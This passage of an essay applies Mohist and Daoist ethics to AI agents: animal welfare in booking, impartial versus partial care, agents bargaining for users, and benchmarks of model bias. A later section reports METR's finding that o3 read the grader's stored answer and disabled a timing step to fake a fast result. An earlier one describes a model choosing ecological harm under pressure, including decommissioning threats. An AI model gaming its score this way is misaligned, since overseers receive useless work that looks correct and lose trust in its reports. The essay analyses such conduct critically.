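*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them book outings for users who did not mention animal welfare. A random choice would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 19%. Telling the models that they worked for an ethical travel company raised the scores by 17 to 77 percentage points. But the researchers had made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a low score may partly reflect a model giving users what they asked for. The study has no results from human travel agents for comparison.

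*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested a model on decisions in which one option did irreversible harm to ecosystems for a short-term gain, under pressures such as a performance target or a threat of decommissioning. Averaged over six levels of pressure, the model chose the harmful option about 25% of the time. Three versions with extra training chose it between 0.4% and 8.6% of the time. When a prompt told the models to sound green but follow the business numbers, the original model's rate rose to 97%, while the most robust trained version's rate reached 7%.

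The effect of the extra training therefore largely persisted under a prompt that put business first, but the lessons were mostly about usefulness. The companion paper, *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), describes them as facts about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another, including the value of keeping options open. A model that learned only these lessons would spare the oak because its timber might later be useful to somebody.

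An AI system should give animals some weight of their own. The best reason is that animals such as pigs can suffer, and this reason does not depend on Daoism. The *Zhuangzi* also helps explain why "nobody owns it" is a bad reason to run over a boar. Neither consideration determines exactly how much weight animals should get. A sensible default is for an AI agent to avoid harming animals when this requires little sacrifice, and to tell the user when it requires more. The travel agent could mention that the bullfight kills bulls and offer the flamenco show, then let the user decide.

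### Is AI one of the ten thousand things?

Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, asks whether a machine belongs among the ten thousand things that share in the *dao* or is an "artificial abomination" that breaks the continuity between heaven, earth and people. Its argument is mainly historical. Chinese thinkers of the Warring States period already disagreed about machines, and the same questions return whenever technology changes quickly.

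In the excerpt that Big Think published, the editors argue that, in one Daoist view, technology is consistent with the *dao*. They cite the philosopher Gai Fei on practitioners of inner alchemy, a Daoist discipline for achieving immortality, who gave up plant foods for crystals and metals, hoping to gain a metallic body. They also warn that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business and national interests. Song thinks Daoists could accept AI as one more super-being, but also says that AI is not a "natural" development.

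Being part of the *dao* does not entitle a thing to protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chinese thinkers distinguished natural kinds, artefacts and practices, and all three are parts of one *dao*. As an artefact, an AI system is part of the *dao*, but so are a sword and a rubbish heap.

Whether AI is a *forced* contrivance depends on what its makers forced. Bo Le's horses had a way of life before he trained them, whereas a language model starts as random numbers, with no habits for training to violate. Chapter 9 of the *Zhuangzi* also objects to craftsmen forcing clay and wood to fit the compass and square, but taken literally, that objection would rule out pottery. A Daoist would have better grounds for objecting to what AI does to other things, for example if a data centre drained a river.

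It would be dangerous to conclude from the *Laozi* that developers should respect a trained model's settled tendencies as its naturalness and stop correcting it. A tendency to deceive users is no more worth keeping because it comes easily to the model. If AI systems turned out to have feelings, there would be reason to treat them with care because of those feelings, not because the systems are "self-so".

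### When natures conflict

Suppose an AI system manages an island where rats brought by ships eat the eggs of ground-nesting seabirds. If the system leaves the rats alone, the birds will die out, but poisoning the rats would mean using force against animals that are behaving naturally. Chapter 5 of the *Daodejing* does not settle the choice, since Heaven favours neither. A rule to undo human interference would favour the birds, but it needs a date to go back to, and after a thousand years the rats may be as much a part of the island as the birds. Designers of low-impact AI also face this problem of choosing a baseline.

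Naturalness still offers some guidance. It is a reason not to redesign the birds to nest indoors or breed rats that eat only grass. Chapter 64's advice to act while trouble is small would have meant inspecting the ships before they landed. Once the rats are ashore, though, the principle "let things be themselves" is no help in choosing between them and the birds. The system could reasonably choose the birds if they live nowhere else, because extinction is permanent and there are plenty of rats on the mainland. It should also look for the least painful way to remove the rats. These are good reasons, but they depend on comparing losses and suffering, and naturalness alone provides no way to do that.

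## Impartial care, graded love and whose side an AI takes

Choosing between seabirds and rats requires a view about whose losses count, and how much. The Mohists had such a view about human beings. They demanded impartial care, and argued for it in chapters 14 to 16 of the *Mozi*.

Defoort (2005) argues in *The Growing Scope of Jian 兼* that the Mohists demanded more as they rewrote their doctrine of impartial care. In chapter 14 of the *Mozi*, people should care for each other, which mostly means no longer injuring each other. In chapter 15, they should also benefit each other. In chapter 16, they should feed the hungry and look after widowers and orphans who have no family. Ding Weixiang thinks the doctrine moved the other way, from a radical ideal to a compromise with added talk of reciprocity and benefit. Defoort's reading is more convincing, because help for people who cannot repay it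 is missing from chapter 14 and clearest in chapter 16.

### Partiality as the cause of harm

Chapter 16 has the main argument in its fullest form:

1. The greatest harms in the world include large states attacking small ones, the strong robbing the weak and the cunning deceiving the simple, along with heartless rulers and undutiful sons.
2. These harms come from hating and injuring others, not from loving and benefiting them.
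3. People who hate and injure others are partial.
4. So partiality causes the greatest harms, and it is wrong.
5. If people regarded the states, cities and families of others as their own, nobody would attack them.
6. So impartial care should replace partiality.

The Mohist word for partiality, *bie*, means excluding other people from one's concern altogether, not just caring about them somewhat less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Mohists never seriously considered the second possibility, which is why critics charge them with a false dichotomy. Their argument against partiality does not apply to a man who loves his own children best but would never rob his neighbour. It establishes that everyone deserves some concern, but not how much.

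The second premise is also too simple. A ruler who expects to be attacked may attack first, even if he does not hate his neighbour. Mutual care would stop that war only if each ruler knew that the other cared.

Defoort finds another gap in chapter 14, where the Mohists condemn the undutiful son, the thief and the warlike lord alike as people who love only themselves. But a lord who seized land often did it for his clan, and many contemporaries admired him as a good son. The thief, too, steals for his household. The Mohists did not address this ambiguity, though they could have used it to strengthen their argument. Devotion to a group can do more damage than selfishness, since few soldiers will die for a man who openly cares about nobody else.

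The philosopher Loy Hui-chieh raises a different objection, that chapter 14 describes an undutiful son as one who injures his father to benefit himself, when there is more to being a good son than not injuring anyone. Robins, in *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, replies that only chapter 14 puts it this way. In chapter 15, fathers and sons who do not care for each other are not loving and filial. On that reading the Mohists do not have a crude idea of family life, but "sons are undutiful because they do not care" explains very little.

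### Whom would you trust with your family?

Most critics in chapter 16 grant that impartial care is good but ask whether anyone could practice it. The Mohists answer with a story about two men who both act as they say. The partial man says he cannot care for a friend as he does for himself, and he leaves his friend hungry, cold, sick and unburied. The impartial man feeds, clothes, nurses and buries his friend. Someone leaving for a war, or on a mission to a distant state, who may never come back must then choose one of them to look after his parents, wife and children. On such occasions "there are no fools in the world", in W. P. Mei's translation. The Mohists argue that even people who reject impartial care would pick the impartial man, so their choices contradict their words.

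No Confucian would defend the partial man in this story. A fairer test would add a third candidate, who puts his own children first, yours second and strangers' children far behind. In a famine, the strictly impartial man might give your children's rice to hungrier children across the street. Many parents would prefer the third man to him, though they would most prefer a caretaker partial to their own family.

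Choosing an impartial caretaker does not commit anyone to being impartial either. A thief can want an honest banker without contradicting himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists saw a contradiction because they took every such choice to be a choice of *dao*, a code for the whole society. Wanting everybody else to follow the code while exempting oneself then looked incoherent, though it is only selfish. The story is a better answer to the critics' question of whether impartial care could work as a policy, since it gives most people a reason to want impartial neighbours.

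The choice between two rulers has the same form. In a year of plague, the partial ruler reflects that life is short and lets his people die in ditches, while the impartial one puts their needs before his own. Everyone would follow the impartial ruler. This choice also leaves out a middle case, since a real ruler is more likely to favour his home district than to care for nobody. But the conclusion is far more convincing for rulers than for friends. A ruler has power over people who cannot easily leave, and the Mohists expected only government leaders to work equally for everyone. A Confucian could agree that a magistrate giving out grain should not serve his cousins first.

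### The filial son's bargain

A deeper objection in chapter 16 is that impartial care might harm a man's own parents. The Mohists reply that a filial son wants other people to care for his parents, and that people return the treatment they receive, as in the old song where someone throws a peach and gets a plum back. They conclude that he should begin by caring for other people's parents.

The middle step is true often enough to be useful, but it supports kindness only to people who can repay it. It gives the son no reason to help a childless old man, whom the Mohists particularly wanted to help. The reply also assumes that he must begin by either loving or hating other people's parents, when he could look after his own and leave the rest alone. By the same argument, he should hire a nurse if that would do his parents more good.

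Critics have objected to the Mohists' appeal to self-interest here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the Mohists were addressing people who doubted that anything else would move them. In other essays, the Mohists assumed that most people want to do what is right. Giving a sceptic a reason he already accepts is not dishonest. But self-interest gives people a reason to care for others only as far as they can expect care in return, which falls far short of regarding a stranger's parents as one's own.

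### How impartial is impartial care?

Suppose a father has one free evening, and both his daughter and the girl next door need help with arithmetic. If impartial care only forbids harming outsiders, he may teach his daughter and forget the other girl. If it requires equal treatment, he should split the evening or toss a coin. On a reading between these two, impartial care means equal concern in judgment. He can then teach his daughter, because children in general do better when parents look after their own, but he must also want the girl next door to have somebody to help her.

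Scholars have defended versions of all three. Loy thinks the argument of chapter 14 needs only a refusal to harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a concern that does not distinguish between self and other or between associates and strangers. Taken literally, this suggests equal treatment. The Later Mohists took the middle position, wanting equal care for everyone but more benefit for some than for others, depending on the relationship. However, Kim (2025), in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, finds that they sometimes suspended their love of innocent people for the world's greater benefit.

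The middle reading suits chapter 16 best. A ban on harm is too weak, because the person the chapter holds up as a model also nurses and buries his friends. Equal treatment is too strong, because the chapter ends with the promise that fathers will be affectionate and sons filial, and a father who treated other people's children exactly like his own would hardly be affectionate.

Robins considers another compromise, which requires people to be equally concerned to *help* anyone in need. Suppose an elderly couple would be destitute if their children stopped supporting them. If that support counts as help, the children owe as much to every other elderly couple. If it doesn't, the children owe their parents nothing until after they have abandoned them. Equal concern in judgment avoids this problem because a general rule can make children responsible for their own parents.

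### Mencius and the Mohist who buried his parents well

Mencius attacked impartial care in two passages. In the first, 3B9, he complains that the doctrines of Yang Zhu and Mo Di fill the world. He says Yang's principle of "each one for himself" leaves no place for a ruler, and Mo's principle of loving all equally "does not acknowledge the peculiar affection due to a father" (*Teng Wen Gong II*, Chinese Text Project translation). Mencius says that anyone who acknowledges neither ruler nor father is a beast.

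The podcast *Episode 28 of This Is the Way* distinguishes two readings of Mencius's charge against the Mohists, one about their behaviour and one about their attitude. The charge is unfair as a description of their behaviour, since they listed undutiful sons among the world's calamities. It is more interesting as a charge about attitude, because a Mohist might bring his father soup every evening on the grounds that the world goes better when sons do so, and his father might still feel that something was missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the Mohists counted being a good son as part of the benefit they wanted, not just as a means to it, but a Mohist who gives this reply concedes much of what Mencius wanted.

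In the second passage, 3A5, Mencius debates a Mohist named Yi Zhi through a go-between. Mencius points out that Mohists favour plain funerals, yet Yi gave his own parents lavish funerals. Yi replies by citing the Confucians' own classics, which say the ancients cared for the people as if watching over an infant. Yi takes this to mean that love has no degrees, though people begin to practise it with their parents.

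Mencius asks whether Yi really thinks a man feels the same affection for his brother's child as for a neighbour's baby. He adds that Heaven gives each creature one root, and Yi has given it two. He then imagines a time before burial, when people threw their dead parents into ditches. Some of them later passed by and saw foxes eating the bodies and flies biting them. They broke into a sweat, and not for show. They went home for baskets and spades to cover the bodies. Yi is thoughtful for a while, then says that Mencius has instructed him.

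Yi gave in too quickly. The question about the nephew concerns what people feel, and his formula already allowed for that by letting the practice of care begin with parents. The ditch story, though moving, ends with a plain burial under baskets of earth, which any Mohist could approve of. Mencius did expose a gap between Yi's principles and his conduct. Yi had spent more on burying his parents than his doctrine allowed, presumably because they were his own.

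Nobody is sure what the two roots are. The podcast suggests that Yi drew his feelings from human nature and his principles from doctrine. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* takes them to be the particular and universal attitudes that Mohists tried to hold at once. If the podcast is right, Mencius was worried about people whose principles have become disconnected from their feelings, and that worry applies beyond funerals.

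### Modern defences of family partiality

The hardest case for the Confucians is one Mencius himself accepted. Asked what the sage emperor Shun would do if his father committed murder, Mencius said that Shun could not forbid the arrest, but would throw away the empire like a worn sandal, carry his father off in secret, and live happily by the sea. Lambert, in *Love's Extension*, quotes this beside the story of the stolen sheep, and reports that critics have blamed such thinking for nepotism and corruption. Even the twentieth-century Confucian Xiong Shili called the family "the source of all evil".

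Lambert distinguishes four replies: Confucian texts may already value impartiality; Confucians could borrow it from elsewhere; other ideals, such as harmony, may outrank it; or family feeling, suitably extended, may produce roughly the same results. Lambert develops the last reply, and Schwitzgebel (2025) describes the psychology behind it. Unlike the golden rule, which starts from oneself, extension starts from a person one already loves, so that what a woman wants for her sister becomes a reason to want it for other women.

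This is a more believable account of how people come to care about strangers than anything in the *Mozi*, but it gives no guidance for when the sister and a stranger compete for the same job. Tao Jiang argues that the link between family and politics in Mencius was more ambiguous than readers assume, and Shun's case supports this. Shun does not pardon his father, and he gives up his office before helping him. So even on a Confucian view, rulers should not use public power on behalf of their families, though the murdered man's relatives still get no justice.

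### Two agents bargain for two users

Anyone who gives an AI assistant a password and a bank card is in a position like that of the soldier leaving for war. This comparison, like the others here between these texts and AI, is an inference. Such a user wants the third candidate, an assistant that puts the user first. Every other user wants the same, which becomes a problem when their assistants have to deal with one another.

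In a hypothetical case, two small firms share a warehouse and send AI agents to divide up the delivery slots. An agent that weighs everyone's interests truthfully says which slots its firm needs and gives up the rest. A partial agent claims to need all of them. The numbers are invented and show what each firm gains.

| | Firm B's agent is impartial | Firm B's agent is partial |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's agent is impartial | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
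| Firm A's agent is partial | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B's agent is impartial, A gets 4 with a partial agent and 3 with an impartial one. If B's agent is partial, A gets 1 with a partial agent and 0 with an impartial one. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms buy partial agents and get 1 each, when two impartial agents would have given them 3 each. This is the standard prisoner's dilemma, and it shows why the caretaker argument fails as an argument to individuals. Each firm wants the other to have an impartial agent but does better with a partial one itself.

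A truly impartial agent, which counts both firms' gains equally, should give way to a partial opponent every time. Its own firm then gets 0, but the two firms together get 4, compared with 2 if both agents were partial. Few customers would renew their subscription to an agent that let their own firm get nothing.

Chapter 16 says people fail to practise impartial care only because no superior encourages it with rewards and punishments. The warehouse could do this by charging a penalty for bluffing. If the penalty were more than 1, partiality would earn less than 3 against an impartial agent and less than 0 against a partial one, so both firms would switch to impartial agents. If the warehouse caught only one bluff in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

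Repeated dealings can do the same work without a superior, which is the sound part of the filial son's argument. Let *d* be the chance that the agents will meet again after each round, and suppose each stays impartial until the other bluffs and is partial ever after. Honesty then pays if

3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which holds whenever *d* is at least one third. Firms that share a warehouse for years would pass easily. Strangers selling a bicycle online would not.

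A common rule must also define who counts as "everyone". If two shops' agents considered each other's profits but not their customers' interests, they might agree to raise prices at the customers' expense.

### Loyalty with limits

Developers could build a loyal agent, which counts only its user's interests; an impartial agent, which counts everyone's interests equally; or a loyal agent with duties to third parties. The difference is clear when an agent is selling its user's car and the brakes are worn.

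| Design | What it does about the brakes | What it does about the seller's lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Hides the fault if it can | Keeps it secret |
| Impartial | Tells the buyer | Reveals it if the buyer needs the money more |
| Loyal, with duties to third parties | Tells the buyer | Keeps it secret |

The purely loyal agent repeats the mistake of the admired lord who conquers for his clan. The impartial agent would be hard to confide in, and it would have to guess from a short conversation which of two strangers needed the money more. The third design is best for most personal assistants. It is also close to the Later Mohist position, since a developer can care equally about buyers and sellers and still give each their own agent, much as a court allows each side a lawyer.

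That defence weakens when only one side has an agent, or when one agent is much cleverer. If a tenant bargains alone against a landlord's AI, the AI's duties should include not exploiting an obvious misunderstanding, as well as not lying. Where an AI system allocates kidneys or public housing, the comparison with rulers applies, and the system should have no client. An agent that works for one person but has access to public records should at least follow Shun's example of not using his office for his family, and so should not use those records to favour its client.

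Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes close to the third design. When negotiating for someone, Claude is meant to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank whose instructions a model should follow, with OpenAI first, then developers, then users. An email from the other party in a negotiation has no authority by default. This ranking doesn't determine how far the other party's interests count, which the Model Spec handles mainly by limiting the harm a model may help anyone do.

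### Do language models take sides?

*Social Priors* (2026) had a language model make 2,272 choices between tasks that would benefit its user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The researchers fitted a score to each kind of beneficiary, allowing for how tedious the tasks were. The user scored 1.57 above a third party and 2.82 above the model itself. In the usual form of this statistical method, the gap between user and third party means the model would choose the user's task about 83% of the time when the tasks are otherwise alike. In a retrained version that the researchers labelled antisocial, that gap fell to 0.15, or about 54%. Training can therefore remove most of a model's preference for its user over a third party, but here it did so while lowering every beneficiary's score, so the model did not become kinder to anyone. The test measured which tasks a model would rather do,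 and a model that prefers its user might still refuse to cheat a third party for them.

Models have been much less partial towards relatives than Confucius was. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put 1,296 prompts to six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest. Each prompt describes someone witnessing an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The offences ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. The models answered one of three questions: whether reporting the offence is right, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would.

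| Question | Share of answers in favour of reporting |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% on average |
| Do people report it? | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% on average |

The models predicted that people would protect their families but did not choose to do so themselves. The researchers warn that a policy of not protecting relatives may suit some cultures better than others, and mention duties tied to relationships in East and South Asia, though the comparison with the stolen sheep is an inference. The relative in each story belongs to the witness, but the last question asks what "you" would do. A language model has no relatives, so its answer matters more as a sign of the advice it would give. A user who asks whether to report her brother should hear how reporting him would hurt her family as well as what fairness requires.

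The company that made a model is something like its family. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) added one line to a model's instructions that told it, truthfully or falsely, which model it was. The model's preferences between AI companies reversed completely when the stated identity changed. The experiment measured associations, not advice to customers, but a developer should check whether its assistant recommends rival products fairly.

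Results on nationality are more mixed. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models which of two researchers should receive an academic resource. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, favoured requesters from the richer Global North. Where models favoured the Global South, it was mostly because they treated coming from a poor country as a sign of need, and the preference was weak or absent when both countries had equal incomes. A Mohist would accept giving more to the needy, but nationality is a rough guide to one person's needs.

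*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a good method for conflicts between states. It swaps the countries' roles in a hypothetical dispute and checks whether the model's treatment of them changes. But for three pairs of countries, including China and Taiwan, the favoured country switched when the check was worded differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) likewise found that a single model's preferences among countries could shift with the setting it was used in.

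Researchers also disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) rejects equal treatment as the baseline because some states behave more selfishly than others. It instead measures how far a model's portrayal of each country departs from that country's record. Using the record as the baseline is sensible for descriptions. The Mohists condemned aggressors by name while caring about the people on both sides, so an accurate account of a state's conduct is compatible with equal concern for its citizens.

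None of these experiments directly tests whether an assistant favours its user's compatriots. Researchers could test this by having an agent bargain for a Brazilian user, against another Brazilian in half the trials and a Kenyan in the rest, and comparing its offers. Every other detail would stay the same.

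## The three Mohist goods as an objective

The principle of impartial care establishes whose benefit counts, and the three Mohist goods of wealth, population and order specify what benefit consists of. Chapter 25 of the *Mozi* (*Simplicity in Funerals III* in the Chinese Text Project) introduces these goods with the example of a family. A good son tries to enrich his parents if they are poor, to give them more descendants if they have few, and to restore order if the household is in confusion. A good ruler does the same for the whole world, and a custom is right if it helps with these tasks. The Mohists wrote for rulers, so treating the three goods as an objective for an AI system is an inference.

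### Lavish funerals

The Mohists' main example in chapter 25 is the custom of costly burials and three years of mourning. They agree that the custom would be a filial son's duty if it enriched the poor, increased the population and brought order. They then consider whether it achieves each of these goods in turn.

The Mohists say that seeking wealth through elaborate funerals and mourning is like "seeking a harvest by prohibiting farming". A commoner's funeral could use up everything his family owned, and a lord's could empty the treasury, because gold, jade, carts and horses went into the grave with him. Mourners lived in a hut, slept on straw with a lump of earth for a pillow, and ate so little that a high official needed a stick to walk. During the mourning, the ploughing and weaving went undone.

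People owed three years of mourning for a ruler, parent, wife or eldest son, and shorter periods for other relatives. This held down the population because mourners fell ill from hunger and cold and lived apart from their husbands or wives. The resulting shortages also caused disorder. Younger brothers came to hate elder brothers who gave them no help when asked, and people without food or clothing turned to robbery.

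The Mohists proposed a coffin three inches thick, three shrouds, and a grave deep enough to contain the smell but not deep enough to reach water. Mourners could weep on the way to and from the grave, and then had to return to work.

The argument works against the strictest form of the custom, but it probably exaggerates the harm. A farmer who stopped work for three years would have starved, so few people can have followed the rules to the letter. More disturbingly, the Mohists' list of harms includes people killed to accompany the dead, up to several hundred for an emperor, but they sum up the damage as buried wealth and lost work. They would surely have condemned the killings as murder if asked, but their calculation treats them only as an economic loss.

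### Music

In chapter 32 of the *Mozi* (the Chinese Text Project's *Condemnation of Music I*), Mo Di admits that bells and drums sound pleasant. He condemns music because rulers tax the people to buy instruments and because it takes people away from work. The players have to be young and strong, so farming and weaving lose their best workers, and the audience stops working too. Lord Kang of Qi fed his dancers grain and meat and dressed them in embroidered silk, because thin dancers in coarse cloth would have been unpleasant to watch. The ancient sage kings also taxed people heavily, but they spent the money on boats and carts, which spared people from walking and carrying loads. Mo Di says he would not dare condemn instruments if they were equally useful.

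Mozi names three great worries of the people: hunger, cold, and weariness without rest. A song at the end of the day is arguably a kind of rest, so music might have counted as relief from the third. The Confucian Xunzi went further in the third century BCE, saying in a passage quoted in Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 31 of This Is the Way* that music is joy, which human feelings cannot do without.

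Xunzi was playing on words, because one Chinese character can mean either "music" or "joy". The ambiguity affects another Mohist argument that Kim discusses. When Mo Di asks a Confucian why people make music, the Confucian answers that music is for the sake of music. Mo Di replies that this is like saying a house is for the sake of a house, when the right answer is that it keeps out cold and heat. If the Confucian meant "joy", he had answered the question, but Kim thinks he meant "music". Even on Kim's reading, Mo Di's reply is weak, because reasons have to end somewhere, and a person who says he wants to be warm has not explained why he wants that either.

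The best defence of chapter 32 is about fairness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* points out that nobles used the labour of people who lacked food to provide their own refined pleasures, and suggests that the Mohists gave extra weight to the worst off. This is a strong argument against a tax-funded court orchestra, but it doesn't justify the ban on music that the chapter ends by calling for, since it gives no reason to stop a farmer from singing while hoeing.

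### What order includes and what the list leaves out

Order is the richest of the three goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has at least four elements:

- everyone follows the same moral standards, and good leaders reward and punish fairly by them;
- there is no crime, deceit, harassment or war;
- rulers are benevolent and subjects loyal, fathers are kind and sons filial, and brothers love and respect one another;
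- neighbours share labour, knowledge and surplus goods, and help the destitute.

Kindness between relatives is part of the Mohist good of order, as well as a way of keeping the peace. A city under curfew could therefore have no crime and still lack order, if its fathers were cruel and its neighbours let one another starve.

The Mohist list of goods omits pleasure, freedom and beauty. One Mohist passage even tells people who want to become sages to eliminate joy along with sorrow. Mohism leaves less room for freedom than for pleasure, because its demand for shared moral standards makes open disagreement a kind of disorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Mohism "a refugee ethic", suited to people who were never far from hunger or war. The short list is defensible in those conditions. But the Mohists never asked what people should do with a surplus once everyone was fed, and a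 prosperous society that kept to their list would have little to pursue except further growth.

### Bentham, and what the Mohists were judging

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) also judged conduct by its results, but he held that only happiness, which he understood as pleasure and the absence of pain, was good in itself. He would have counted the enjoyment of Lord Kang's guests as a benefit and then asked whether the dancers' upkeep caused more suffering elsewhere. A Mohist would not count the enjoyment as a benefit at all. The Mohist goods also belong largely to communities, whereas Bentham added up the happiness of individuals. The Mohist list is more practical because a ruler can count sacks of grain and households far more easily than he can measure happiness, but it is also easier to satisfy without making anyone's life better.

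Scholars disagree about whether the Mohists judged acts or whole practices. In *The Ethics of Mozi*, Schneider describes a theory about acts, in which people should always take the action that increases the common good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists judged whole practices, including the attitudes and habits that go with them. A practice is broader than a set of rules, since nobody could write down everything involved in being a good brother.

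Suppose a rich uncle offers to pay for a splendid funeral that would comfort a widow and cost nobody else anything. Someone judging the funeral as a single act might allow it, but someone judging it as a practice would ask what happens when every family feels obliged to match it. Chapter 25 supports judging practices, because its argument concerns what would follow if a state adopted lavish funerals as policy. This approach also suits AI. A company may run one model in millions of conversations, so a lie that seems justified in one of them is in effect a policy of lying in all similar cases.

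It is also unclear whether the Mohists wanted as much benefit as possible. *Is Mohism Really Li-Promotionalism?* questions the standard view that they did (*li* here means "benefit"). Kim also doubts this view, because the Mohists wanted so little beyond the necessities. Their slogan in chapter 32 is to do what benefits people and stop what does not, which doesn't specify how much benefit to produce. The difference matters for a machine because an instruction to produce as much grain as possible can never be completed, unlike an instruction to feed everyone.

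### Two policies and three weights

An AI system choosing between policies would need a way to trade one good against another. In an invented example, policy A sells a village's common pasture to a large estate. The estate farms it more efficiently, but the villagers are left quarrelling over what remains. Policy B pays the villagers to repair their irrigation ditches together.

| | Wealth | Population | Order | Total, equal weights | Total, wealth doubled |
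|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +6 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 10 |
| Policy B | +1 | +1 | +3 | 5 | 6 |

With equal weights B wins by 5 to 4, but if wealth counts double, A wins by 10 to 6. If *w* is the weight on wealth and the other weights stay at 1, A scores 6*w* − 2 and B scores *w* + 4, so A wins whenever *w* is above 1.2. The choice of units can also change which policy wins. An official who measured grain in sacks half the size would double every score for wealth, perhaps without noticing that he had changed the outcome.

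The *Mozi* does not assign weights to the three goods. The Mohists did not need weights to reject the funeral custom, because they thought it failed on all three goods, and an option that is worse on all three loses whatever the weights are. They also expected the goods to rise and fall together, since poverty leads to quarrels and robbery. They gave different advice to different states, so weights that suited a starving state would have been wrong for a rich one that kept attacking its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they never claimed their standards would settle every problem without practical wisdom.

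A ruler can leave the weights vague and argue about each case, but a system that ranks thousands of policies by a single score has to use some weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Its designers could avoid weighting the goods by rejecting any policy that lowers any of them. That would rule out A, but it would also rule out a vaccine that saved thousands of lives at a small cost to the treasury.

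### Raising the goods in ways nobody wants

Even if the three goods were weighted perfectly, a system could raise its score without doing what its designers hoped. It could falsify the measurement, or it could actually increase a good by terrible means.

| Good | What a system might measure | Faking the figure | Raising the good by bad means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Grain in the granaries | Count the same sacks twice | Make people work every waking hour |
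| Population | Names on the register | Leave the dead on it | Force girls to marry |
| Order | Reported crimes and quarrels | Frighten people out of reporting them | Put a guard in every home |

The Mohists themselves proposed forced marriage. In chapter 20 (the Chinese Text Project's *Economy of Expenditures I*), they say that a sage can multiply clothes, weapons and carts by cutting out luxuries, but that people are hard to multiply. They praise an ancient law under which men had to marry by twenty and girls by fifteen. They reckoned that people now married about ten years later than that on average and, at one birth every three years, had two or three fewer children per couple as a result. The arithmetic is sound, but it ignores what a fifteen-year-old girl might want. In the same chapter, the Mohists also blame war and heavy taxes for reducing the population, so the goal of a larger population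 led them to humane advice as well.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a well-documented case of an AI system faking its score. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a certain calculation. The scoring software had already worked out the right answer to check the result, and o3's program found that stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The program looked correct and extremely fast, but it was useless. The model is now old, but the method would work on any measure that a system can reach and alter. For example, an AI system that ran a country's granaries would probably also run the database that counts the sacks, so it could falsify the total.

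Having three goods gives some protection. A system that made people work all night would eventually lose population through illness, and one that put guards in every home would damage the trust between relatives that order includes. This protection depends on measuring kindness, which is much harder than counting grain. If the system counted sons' visits to their parents, it could raise the count by ordering sons to visit. The list offers no protection for things not on it. A human ruler who forgot to mention music would probably still leave some musicians alone, but a system searching for the highest score would have no reason to keep a theatre if a granary could replace it.

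### Benefit as what people are pleased to get

The Later Mohists defined benefit more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohist Canons* (2005) translates their definition as "Benefit is what we get and are happy". They defined harm as what we get and dislike. Under these definitions, benefit can include music, and what counts as a good can change with people's circumstances.

Bentham held that happiness is the good, whereas the Mohists treated it as the sign by which people recognise a good. On their view, the benefit of a winter coat is the coat itself, and the wearer's pleasure is evidence that the coat is good. One objection is that people enjoy some things that harm them, such as heroin. The encyclopedia suggests on the Mohists' behalf that such pleasures are unstable. This reply works better for heroin than for a comforting lie that nobody ever discovers.

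Kim also points out that the definition does not specify who has to be pleased, whether the person who receives the thing, everyone, or people in general. Even if each person's own pleasure defined benefit, Kim argues, the Mohists would have limited it to the old necessities. They worried that people who follow their pleasures get used to each new one and always want more.

An AI system with this pleasure-based definition as its objective would not fill granaries that nobody wanted filled. But it could increase people's pleasure, and so score well, by flattering them.

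### Weighing harms in "The Greater Choosing"

Chapter 44 of the *Mozi*, "The Greater Choosing", discusses what to do when every option is bad. Losing a finger is a harm, but someone who gives up a finger to save the wrist has chosen a benefit. If a robber forces a choice between a finger and a life, losing the finger is a benefit and meeting the robber is the harm. The text adds that other people control the available options. A powerful AI system, however, will often have some control over its options, so it should look for a way to avoid the harm before accepting that someone must suffer it.

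After discussing fingers, the chapter states that if a person's life and death would benefit the world equally, neither is preferable. Puzzlingly, it also holds that someone who gives up his own life to save the world counts as having killed himself for its benefit, but someone who kills another person to save the world does not count as having killed that person for its benefit.

Any reading of the chapter is uncertain because the text is a damaged collection of fragments. Graham built an elaborate theory on it, in which the right action is what an ideally informed sage would want for humanity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mohist Canons* objects that the theory depends heavily on his speculative repair of one badly corrupted passage.

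### When care for the innocent stops

In the chapter, Kim questions the view that the Mohists anticipated Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Some scholars base this view on the Later Mohists' claims that benevolence means loving individuals and that loving a person is unlike loving a horse, which people love for its usefulness. Kim accepts that the Mohists valued people for their own sake, but argues that they first decided whom to care for by looking at the benefit to the world.

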